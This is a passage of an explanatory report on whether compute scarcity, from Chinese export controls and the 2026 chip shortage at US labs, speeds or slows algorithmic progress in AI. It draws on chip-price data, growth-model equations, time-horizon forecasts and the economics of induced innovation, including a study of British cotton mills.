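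Z.ai's experience fits both arguments. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but it fell behind schedule. It put out GLM-5.4 instead, for which it reused a 750-billion-parameter model that it already had. According to Z.ai, a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. As the scarcity argument predicts, a lab that couldn't finish a large model on time turned to a smaller, more efficient one. But Z.ai had already planned the larger model and might well have found the new design anyway.

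### Chips and ideas from elsewhere

Chinese labs kept some access to advanced chips under the controls. Moonshot rents its computing, preferably from overseas suppliers, and VOA quotes the analyst Paul Triolo as saying that Alibaba also relies heavily on data centres abroad. Other labs had stockpiled chips. Mint reports that banned chips worth $1 billion entered China within a few months in 2025. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports a White House allegation that Moonshot used Nvidia chips improperly to make Kimi K3. Outsiders don't know how much computing these companies had, so they can't work out how much algorithmic progress the companies made per chip.

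DeepSeek released its first models after the export controls began, so there are no earlier DeepSeek models to compare them with. Comparing DeepSeek with its US rivals doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either, because they differed in money and staff as well as chips. A lab with the same budget and no export controls might have developed latent attention too.

Chinese labs also used methods whose development others had funded. V3's multi-token prediction builds on the most compute-intensive research in Barnett's catalogue, and the mixture-of-experts design came from Google. DeepSeek also publishes its own methods, so US labs can copy them, which would shrink any lead that chip scarcity had produced.

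Distillation, or learning from a stronger model's outputs, is harder to separate from algorithmic progress because it directly reduces the computing a model needs. Epoch AI guesses that it could cut that computing severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits the model's new architecture.

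US labs have since made distillation harder, which has slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, according to The Business Times' sources. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. The crackdown came just before the remote-access rule, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it won't be clear from the lag alone whether they lacked chips or American models to learn from. Chan expects the loss of distillation to hurt post-training first, and the loss of chips to hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

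## The chip shortage of 2026 at the leading labs

Chinese labs lacked chips because export controls blocked sales to them. In 2026 the leading American labs ran short too, because demand for their models grew faster than the supply of chips. In this section, "hardware progress" means growth in the computing power available to labs and changes in its price.

### Rising rents, rising supply

Customers noticed the shortage in March. Anthropic began restricting use of its Claude models at busy times, and OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other work, as Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* recounts. In April GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its coding bot. Some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

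Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. But the price of an Nvidia H100, first sold in 2022, rose 60% on one-year contracts in the year to October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites different data, which show rises since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Nobody knows these prices precisely, because most deals are private. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

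Chipmakers could not increase output quickly. By April, the three producers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, had sold most of their output for the year. TSMC's most advanced factories were running at full capacity, and a new one takes two to three years to build. Hindustan Times reports that five big data-centre companies had tripled their capital spending since 2024, while about 50 of the largest hardware makers had raised theirs by only half.

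Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing power was growing about 3.3× a year. Demand was growing faster. Epoch AI estimated in May that the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about 10×. To close that gap without raising prices, developers would have to cut the computing power needed per token by about two-thirds every year.

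Labs' computing budgets grew faster than chip rental prices. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI. If both had paid 60% more for all their computing, they would still have got 2.5 and 1.9 times as much as the year before. The true growth could be higher, because many contracts predate the price rise, or lower, because large, secure clusters cost more than the market rate. Dwarkesh Patel notes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. That is about $11 an hour per GPU, roughly twice the spot price.

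The shortage may already be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, that article cited a single executive as saying that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had dropped 30 to 40% within weeks.

### Who gets the chips inside a lab

Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. People familiar with Google told reporters that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process for allocating computing. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab until August, was frustrated at how little of it went to long-term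 research.

These accounts fit the experiment argument, and they suggest speculative work suffers first. But researchers also compete for compute when chips are plentiful, and nobody outside Google knows how many experiments it cancelled.

Smaller companies had fewer ways to get around the shortage. Cloud providers began to demand multi-year contracts, often with 30% paid in advance. For two months, one start-up could not find a suitable contract for 120 GPUs. Half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed far less than a cluster of that size, so a shortage could stop new methods from emerging outside the big labs even while the big labs kept growing.

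Serving customers also took a larger share of the labs' own chips. Patel estimates that it took about a quarter of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and guesses that it now takes at least half. If total computing tripled each year for two years while the share left for research and training fell from 75% to 50%, the computing available for research and training would have grown sixfold, or about 2.4× a year instead of 3×. With the AI Futures Project's elasticity of 0.40, research effort would have grown 43% a year instead of 55%.

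Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, then took up part of the research compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) states that their share of it grew 100-fold in six months. The starting share must therefore have been below 1%, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting or final share. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. That money would rent about 36 H100s around the clock, although OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices.

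These agents don't seem to have crowded out experiments. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since records began in January 2025. OpenAI links this to the agents but adds that its computing supply had also grown a lot, so this result doesn't show what would happen at a lab with a fixed number of chips.

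The same document describes an accidental test. On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the combined GPUs, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

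Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which supports the view that labs are short of computing power more than ideas to test. But this doesn't show that the replacement experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a rough idea of how OpenAI's researchers value chips against colleagues. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Suppose that both sacrifices would slow the team equally, and that research effort is proportional to computing^a × staff^(1−a). Then

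0.7^a = 0.6^(1−a), so a ≈ 0.59

Halving a team's compute would therefore cut its research effort by about 34%, compared with 24% at an elasticity of 0.40. The two medians may come from different people, though. Also, a team that loses staff for three months can postpone work more easily than one that loses them for good.

### A year of progress on flat training compute

Anson Ho of Epoch AI said in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If he is right, this is the closest the leading labs have come to a slowdown in the hardware behind their best models.

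*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the results of 38 tests into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 2.09 on it, and GPT-5, released that August, scores 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year, so GPT-5 was about a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5 after six months. Yet Epoch AI (2025) reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

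Measuring from GPT-4.5 makes progress look faster than it was, because GPT-4.5 was not the best model of its time. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 2.28. The gain from o1 to GPT-5 was 0.37 in eight months, or about 0.55 a year, which is the usual rate.

If training compute normally grows 5× a year and methods improve 3×, effective compute grows 15×. To match that growth in a year when training compute stayed flat, methods would have to improve 15× instead of 3×, so even the usual growth in effective compute would mean that algorithmic progress had become much faster.

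There are two reasons to doubt this. Developers publish very little about the computing they use after pre-training, so the total used to train 2025 models may have grown more than it seems. GPT-5 also got its score in a setting where it reasons at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 doesn't do, so some of its advantage comes from extra computing on each question rather than more efficient training.

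Capabilities have kept rising since then. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, and scored about 8 points higher on Epoch AI's current index, which uses a different scale. That is about 12 points a year. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the models tracked in OpenAI's own version of the index have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. So the shortage did not visibly slow the leading models.

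However, training compute has probably not stayed flat. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the largest models pre-trained in 2024 took perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a data centre due in 2026 could support about 4 × 10^27, or 13 times as much. The leading labs don't publish the actual figures. Ho's observation is reasonable for 2025, but nobody can extend it to the models of late 2026.

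### Data, reasoning, experiments or scarcity?

The timing is evidence against scarcity as the cause of the progress in 2025, since chip rents began to climb only around the end of that year. Before then, OpenAI was paying less for chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*, and its total computing power was growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI chose not to put more computing power into a single training run, and had plenty for everything else.

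Some of that computing presumably went into experiments, which could explain why methods improved quickly. Suppose a lab's research budget grows fourfold while its final training run stays the same size, at 10% of the old budget. Computing for everything else then grows 4.3-fold, which at an elasticity of 0.40 would raise research effort by about 80%. If the final run had also grown fourfold, research effort would still have risen by 74%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the growth in total computing, which a real hardware slowdown would take away.

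Ho favours better data as the explanation, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. Some of that money goes to reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Reasoning models are the other obvious candidate. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the first reasoning models matched older models on hard science and mathematics tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Reinforcement learning produced most of this gain, but its practice tasks are also data, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

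However one divides the credit, these gains relied on earlier hardware. Ho suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then. Ho also thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from the outputs of GPT-4.5. If so, a large training run helped produce later models that seemed not to need one. A lab whose training runs stop growing could probably make fast progress for a year or two by using methods that its existing models have only just become large enough to support. The evidence from 2025 can't show how long the supply of such methods would last.

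### What falling prices measure

Prices give a second view of efficiency, and they cover the shortage itself. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This cost is the price of running a finished model. It depends on how many calculations the model needs and on what each calculation costs, so the part left for better methods depends on what happens to chip prices:

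| Price of a calculation over the year | Fall in calculations needed for a 13-fold cheaper score |
|---|---|
| Falls by a factor of 1.49, the recent trend | 8.7× |
| Stays the same | 13× |
| Rises by 60% | 21× |

The last row isn't enough to show that scarcity sped up algorithmic progress in 2026. If the cost of reaching a given score kept falling at the old rate while chip rents rose 60%, efficiency must have improved faster than before. But the 13-fold figure is an average over a longer period, mostly before the shortage. Labs have also been moving from old chips, which now cost more to rent, to new ones that do more calculations for the money.

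Token prices kept falling during the shortage. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that they had dropped nearly 60% since May. In the same period, some customers renewed rentals of older Nvidia chips at up to twice the original rate. Thinner profits don't seem to explain the longer-term decline in prices, at least at OpenAI, where server costs for paying users fell from about 65% of revenue in January 2024 to about 30% in October 2025.

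Better serving software explains only a little. OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped cut serving costs by 20%, and that other changes had made token generation over 15% more efficient, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Together, these changes make serving about 1.4 times as efficient. Larger savings come from smaller models that match older, bigger ones. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says its mid-sized Terra model equals GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price.

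A model that is cheaper to run can take more compute to train. Suppose a lab trains one model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and another with 50 billion parameters on 8 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the first and 2.4 × 10^24 for the second. If they perform equally well, the second costs half as much to run. This is rapid progress in the price of a benchmark score, but a decline in training efficiency, which is how algorithmic progress is usually measured.

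Labs that turn customers away for lack of chips have a strong reason to shift effort toward algorithms that need less hardware. Reed Albergotti argued early in the shortage, in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that scarcity would cause this shift, and there are signs of it. In March, with memory chips almost sold out, Google unveiled TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs, but this was so early in the shortage that Google had probably started the work beforehand. No published figures show whether training methods improved faster in 2026 than in 2025.

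### Do efficient models save chips?

When DeepSeek's cheap models became famous in early 2025, Epoch AI argued that AI companies would buy more chips, while many commentators expected them to buy fewer because the same work now took less computing. Epoch AI reasoned that better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same computing produces a more capable model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers give it work that people or other tools used to do.

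Epoch AI doesn't claim that this is a law. Studies of energy usually find that efficiency reduces total use, contrary to the Jevons paradox, the idea that people burn more of a fuel when machines use it more efficiently. The outcome depends on how much use rises when the price falls. If the price of a token falls by 60%, spending stays level only if customers use 2.5 times as many tokens. If they use only twice as many, spending falls by a fifth.

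The history of computers supports both sides. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, but has since fallen to about 0.6%, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. The same could happen with AI. Once everyone has a good enough chatbot, a method that halves the computation it requires would mostly reduce the number of chips needed. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this if it learns to do most of the work that people do at computers, because the market for labour is much bigger.

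For most of 2026, events supported Epoch AI's view. Tokens got cheaper, but companies still competed for chips. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in April that the prediction that computing needs would fall was not coming true, because coding agents call a model many times for one task (*AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative*, in Broadband Breakfast).

By early December there was some evidence on the other side. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites data from two companies that track AI use and spending. Spending had stalled, partly because customers did not use enough extra tokens to make up for lower prices, and some AI companies were reselling rented computing power they did not need. But the article also reports that three indices of GPU rents had stayed fairly stable, which could mean that chips were poorly distributed among companies rather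 than too plentiful overall. These data are mixed and cover only a few weeks, so they can't settle a question about spending over several years.

If Epoch AI is right, algorithmic progress helped cause the shortage. In an extreme example, Patel says that an H100 that could do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price, even though the chip would be no different.

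## Models of what slower compute growth would do

In this section, hardware progress means growth in the computing power that labs use for research and training. The leading labs' total computing power kept growing through the shortage of 2026, so nobody has yet seen what a lasting slowdown would do to their research, and forecasters rely on models. In most of these models, slower hardware progress also slows algorithmic progress, largely because the modellers assume that research needs computing. The economic theory of induced innovation allows for the opposite result.

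### From compute growth to algorithmic growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, adapt an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas. A is the efficiency of AI methods, so it doubles when the same performance needs half the training compute. E is experimental compute. The speed at which A rises is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more researchers find when they can run more experiments. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the rate of growth:

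growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Suppose E grows by the same percentage every year. If A grows slowly, the top of the fraction pulls ahead of the bottom and progress speeds up. If A grows very fast, the bottom pulls ahead and progress slows. The rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast, which means

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are compared on a log scale, so half of 3× a year is √3, or 1.73× a year. If λ/β is 0.95, algorithms improve 2.8× a year when experimental compute grows 3× a year, and 1.7× a year when it grows 1.73×. If compute stopped growing, researchers would keep finding improvements, but the rate of progress would fall towards zero.

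Scarcity can't speed up progress in this model, because less E always means fewer discoveries. Whitfill and colleagues say they left researchers out of the model mainly because computing is plausibly the bottleneck and because leaving them out keeps the mathematics simple.

### Adding researchers

An appendix to the same paper adds research labour, L, with a share α (alpha) of research effort. Computing has the remaining share:

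growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

The appendix sets α at 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for the number. But in that article 0.67 is the share of computing, so α should be 0.33. The article's estimate of λ/β depends on the same number. Ho and Whitfill took OpenAI's growth after November 2022, with compute up about 3.7× a year, staff 2.3× and the efficiency of methods 3×, and divided output growth by input growth:

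λ/β = log 3.0 / (0.67 × log 3.7 + 0.33 × log 2.3) ≈ 0.95

With the shares the other way round, the same data would give about 1.10.

The table shows the formula's results if λ/β is 0.95, staff grow 1.6× a year (the appendix's figure for OpenAI) and compute grows 3× a year before the slowdown.

| | α = 0.67, as in the appendix | α = 0.33, as in the cited article |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress before the slowdown | 1.9× a year | 2.3× a year |
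| After the growth rate of compute halves | 1.6× a year | 1.6× a year |
| If compute stops growing | 1.35× a year | 1.16× a year |
| Staff growth needed to offset the halving | 2.1× a year | 4.9× a year |

Progress slows to about 1.6× a year with either share, but the share affects how much hiring would make up for the slowdown. With one, a lab would have to expand its staff 2.1× a year instead of 1.6×, which it might manage for a while. With the other, it would have to expand 4.9× a year and would have 117 times as many people after three years.

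The 0.67 is a rough estimate. Ho and Whitfill assume that a lab in a competitive market divides its research money according to what each input contributes, so computing's share of spending equals its elasticity. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which makes computing's share 59%. The share rises to about 75% after counting only research staff, adding their equity and including more kinds of research computing. The 0.67 is the midpoint of these two figures. The AI Futures Project's elasticity is much lower, at 0.40. If labour made up the other 0.60, staff growth of 2.3× a year would be enough.

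A deeper problem, shared with Hanson's coincidence, is that the estimate of λ/β divides one steady trend by another. It also treats all algorithmic progress as the result of OpenAI's own spending. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI uses ideas from academic research, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly.

### Could the money saved on chips pay for researchers?

OpenAI's 2024 budget allows a rough estimate of how much money slower compute growth would free. If the price of computing keeps falling by a factor of 1.49 a year, as it has recently, three times the research computing that $1 billion buys would cost about $2.0 billion a year later. Buying only 1.73 times as much would cost about $1.16 billion, or about $850 million less.

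With constant salaries, raising staff growth from 1.6× to 2.1× would add about $350 million to a $700 million payroll, which the savings would more than cover. Raising it to 4.9× would add about $2.3 billion. If computing has the larger share, the savings would run out in the first year.

The lab would have these savings only if it had money for chips but couldn't buy them, because factories were full or a government blocked the sale. If price-performance stalled, the lab would spend the same $2.0 billion and get twice as much computing rather than three times as much, with nothing left over. If investors had cut its budget, it would have less money for chips and for other uses. Even in a shortage, the chips it did get might cost more, as they did in 2026.

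Spending more also doesn't quickly increase the number of experienced researchers. If every lab tries to hire from the same small group, much of the money goes into higher pay. Google's $2.7 billion deal to bring back Noam Shazeer is an extreme example.

### How soon the slowdown would arrive

The formula gives the long-run rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress gets halfway to this rate within months because inputs are growing so quickly, and that it would take somewhat longer after a slowdown. But the speed of adjustment depends on β alone, and only the ratio λ/β can be inferred from growth trends.

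Half of the fall from 2.3× to 1.6× a year happens in about 11 months if β is 1, but takes about three years if β is 0.3 and λ is smaller in proportion. A short slowdown could therefore have little visible effect on methods, and a study of the year after it began could miss most of the fall.

A sudden loss of chips has a different effect from slower growth. Suppose a lab loses nine tenths of its experimental compute once, keeps its staff, and then grows as fast as before. With computing's share at 0.67, the lab's rate of progress drops and later recovers, but the efficiency of its methods stays about 4.3 times lower than it would have been. If efficiency normally improves 2.3× a year, that is a permanent delay of about 1.7 years. If the lab's training compute is also ten times smaller, the total delay is nearly two years.

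The average lag of Chinese labs, about seven months, is much shorter than that. The formula doesn't account for borrowing from better-supplied rivals, which those labs could do. It therefore fits a whole field, or a lab that has to find everything itself, better than one that can copy others.

### Projections for longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues use their model to forecast the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. If an agent succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person one hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

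They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute. If the relationship is a power law,

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ (gamma) is about 0.454. With the same methods, ten times more training compute then makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. In their main version, without labour, A grows in proportion to compute, so the whole right-hand side does too. If training and experimental compute both grow 3× a year, the horizon doubles about every 8.6 months. Halving their growth rate doubles that to about 17 months.

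Including labour changes the result only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then reduce growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. At 3× a year, the formula gives 41% with the appendix's shares and 46% with the corrected ones.

To check the power law, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share nearly all their methods, so differences between them should come mostly from compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after the team corrected for Meta having trained its small and large models on the same amount of text. The team inferred Qwen's horizons from other test results, and Qwen's line seemed to flatten among the largest models.

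This test gives reasonable support for the link between compute and capability. It does not support the claim that algorithmic progress needs experimental compute, because methods are the same throughout each family. A reader who thinks scarce compute would improve methods could accept the test and still reject the forecast.

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's September 2025 spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028. They assumed that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate and that compute per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute growth stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

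Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. Allowing for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data increases the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven. Because versions of the same model differ this much, the direction of the forecast is more useful than its dates.

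### Scarcity as a guide to inventors

The idea of induced innovation goes back to at least 1932, when John Hicks, as Acemoglu recounts, wrote in *The Theory of Wages* that a change in input prices was "a spur to invention" aimed at saving whatever had become expensive. According to a well-known later version, nineteenth-century America mechanised faster than Britain because its labour was scarce.

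In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Acemoglu argues that scarce labour encourages innovation if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, and discourages it if the technology makes an extra worker more valuable. He adds that many standard economic models don't allow for the first case.

The same test applies to chips. In the time-horizon model, capability is proportional to (A × C)^0.454, so doubling the efficiency of methods makes an extra unit of training compute add about 1.37 times as much capability as before. Because better methods make chips more valuable in this case, a shortage of chips would discourage work on methods. But if customers only want a chatbot of fixed quality, a method that halves the compute it needs leaves some chips idle and makes an extra chip less valuable. A shortage would then encourage work on methods. Labs probably face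 both situations, the first when they train a new flagship model and the second when they serve an established product.

Hicks's idea concerns the direction of invention as well as its amount. The best evidence on direction comes from cotton. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, studied British textile mills during the American Civil War. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The Union navy's blockade of Southern ports then cut off most of the American supply. The mills' output fell by as much as half, and they turned to Indian cotton, which was lower quality and harder to clean.

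Patents for three kinds of machine that prepared cotton for spinning, and were especially important for Indian cotton, rose sharply compared with patents for other spinning technology. Simple improvements came within a year, more advanced machines followed, and the surge peaked three years into the war. One large manufacturer went through four designs of cotton gin (a machine that separates fibre from seeds) in four years. Hanlon calculates that mills using Indian cotton wasted 19 to 30% less in 1868 than in 1862.

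Despite the study's title, these inventors mainly improved the use of Indian cotton, which had become relatively more plentiful, rather than finding ways to use less of the scarce American cotton. Acemoglu's 2002 theory explains why. When an input becomes more plentiful, inventions for it have a larger market, but the goods made from it also get cheaper, which makes those inventions less profitable. If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is above 1, the market effect is stronger and inventors work on the more plentiful input. If it is below 1, they work on the scarcer input, as Hicks expected.

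If the elasticity is above 2, so much invention goes into the plentiful input that its relative price ends up higher than before. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, but it recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but they attracted little invention, and their relative prices stayed low while supplies were high. Earlier work had estimated the elasticity between Indian and American cotton at 1.96. Hanlon's estimates were above 5.5 but imprecise.

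Weaker chips are a close substitute for the best ones, much as Indian cotton was for American. A lab that can't buy Nvidia's best chips should therefore put effort into making other chips work, and DeepSeek's work with Huawei's Ascend series is consistent with this. If all computing became scarce, labs would have to replace it with something much less similar, such as research labour, so their response is harder to predict. The evidence on whether computing and research labour are substitutes is inconclusive, because Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the same analysis.

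The cotton study also doesn't establish whether invention sped up overall. It shows more patents in some technologies than in others, which could happen even if the industry as a whole became less inventive. AI also differs from cotton because researchers have to use computing to find ways to save it, while an inventor could presumably test a new gin on a few bales of cotton.

### Methods that need scale

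Cunningham and colleagues bring the two lines of argument together in an appendix. In the usual formula for effective compute, here written A × T, better methods help just as much when training compute T is fixed. For an extreme version of scale-dependent innovation, the appendix replaces this with

C = min(A, T) × T

where C stands for AI capabilities. Methods help only up to the point where A equals T. Beyond that, they are too advanced for the available computing. The table compares the two formulas, in arbitrary units.

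| Methods (A) | Training compute (T) | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

The improvement from 5 to 10 has an effect under both formulas. The improvement from 10 to 20 has no effect under the new formula until training compute also reaches 20, when capabilities jump fourfold. If compute stopped growing at 10, measured algorithmic progress would stop soon afterwards, even though researchers kept inventing new methods. Unused methods could then accumulate during a freeze and be available once larger training runs became possible.

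*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses scaling experiments to argue that compute growth drives most measured progress in methods, and this argument is the reason for the new formula. But the appendix also offers a counterargument, that labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to grow. A lab that expects a hundred times more compute in a few years has little reason to perfect a method for its present scale. If everyone expected a lasting limit, researchers might find methods that use small training runs increasingly well, as academic labs already do to some extent.

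This reply depends heavily on what labs expect. A permanent treaty limit would give them a reason to change direction. A shortage that they expect to end in two years would give them much less reason, since methods that need scale would soon be useful again. The cases of 2022 to 2026 are poor tests of the reply because Chinese labs hoped for domestic chips or looser rules, and American labs had already ordered more compute.

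Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the size of such a redirection to future work, but the growth formula gives a sense of how large it would need to be to offset slower compute growth. When compute growth falls from 3× to 1.73× a year and computing's share is 0.67, the yearly growth factor of research effort is 1.44 times smaller than it would have been. A change of direction that doubled the productivity of research would offset the accumulated loss for about 1.9 years, after which the lab would need another doubling. Scarcity could therefore speed up progress for a while and still slow it in the long run, unless it keeps leading researchers to more productive directions.

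### Forecasting the slowdown itself

Any such forecast also needs a forecast of compute growth, and those have a poor record. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, CSET, January 2022) is the main example. It forecast a slowdown and said that it might already have begun.

CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* described computing for the largest models as growing more slowly in the early 2020s, and demand for such models as limited. Demand then rose sharply, and training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Lohn and Musser had good reasons to worry about costs and chip supply, but they greatly underestimated how much companies were willing to spend.

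Their other prediction, that better algorithms and chip designs would make up for only part of the lost growth, remains untested. Mertens and colleagues also expect frontier progress to slow significantly if it has to depend more on methods. As an example of the predicted shift to particular applications, CSET cited AlphaFold, an AI system that made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of computing.

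Lohn and Musser also advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. The growth formula only partly supports this advice. If computing's share is 0.67, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 26%, while doubling computing raises it by 59%. The advice makes the most sense if more computing is impossible to get.

In September 2025, Epoch AI made a newer forecast of a slowdown, based on lead times, the delay between planning a project and using the finished system. A lab can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. Because investors want to see results from one stage before they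 pay for the next, longer lead times slow growth.

OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing, and the stock was growing 2.2× a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated 2035 after accounting for lead times, which implies average growth of about 1.5× a year. If computing per dollar also grows 1.49× a year, total computing power grows about 2.3× a year instead of 3.3×. With computing's share at 0.67 and staff growing 1.6× a year, the formula gives algorithmic progress of about 1.95× a year instead of 2.5×.

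According to Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, spending at the largest labs has so far grown faster than this. OpenAI's president said it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's data-centre plans could mean growth of about 2.5× a year to the end of 2027, compared with 3× from 2023 to 2025. This would be a mild slowdown. The lead-time argument may still hold for later in the decade, when labs need new factories, but CSET's experience is a reason not to rely on the date.

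### What a complete stop would do

The AI Futures Project's forecasters modeled a more extreme case, in which experimental and training compute stop growing altogether. With one forecaster's settings, AI takes over all the coding work at a leading lab in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039, which makes the wait from 2027 about four times as long. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the delay is only about a year, to March 2031, because by 2029 the lab already has far more compute and has made most of the necessary progress.

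The reasoning behind the 2027 result resembles the growth formula, with different numbers:

- Experimental compute now grows about 3× a year and human labour about 2×, and both slow to about 2× and 1.5× by 2030.
- The elasticity for experimental compute is 0.40, as before, while a hundred times more labour gives perhaps 3 times more research effort.
- Experimental compute therefore provides about 70% of the growth in research effort.

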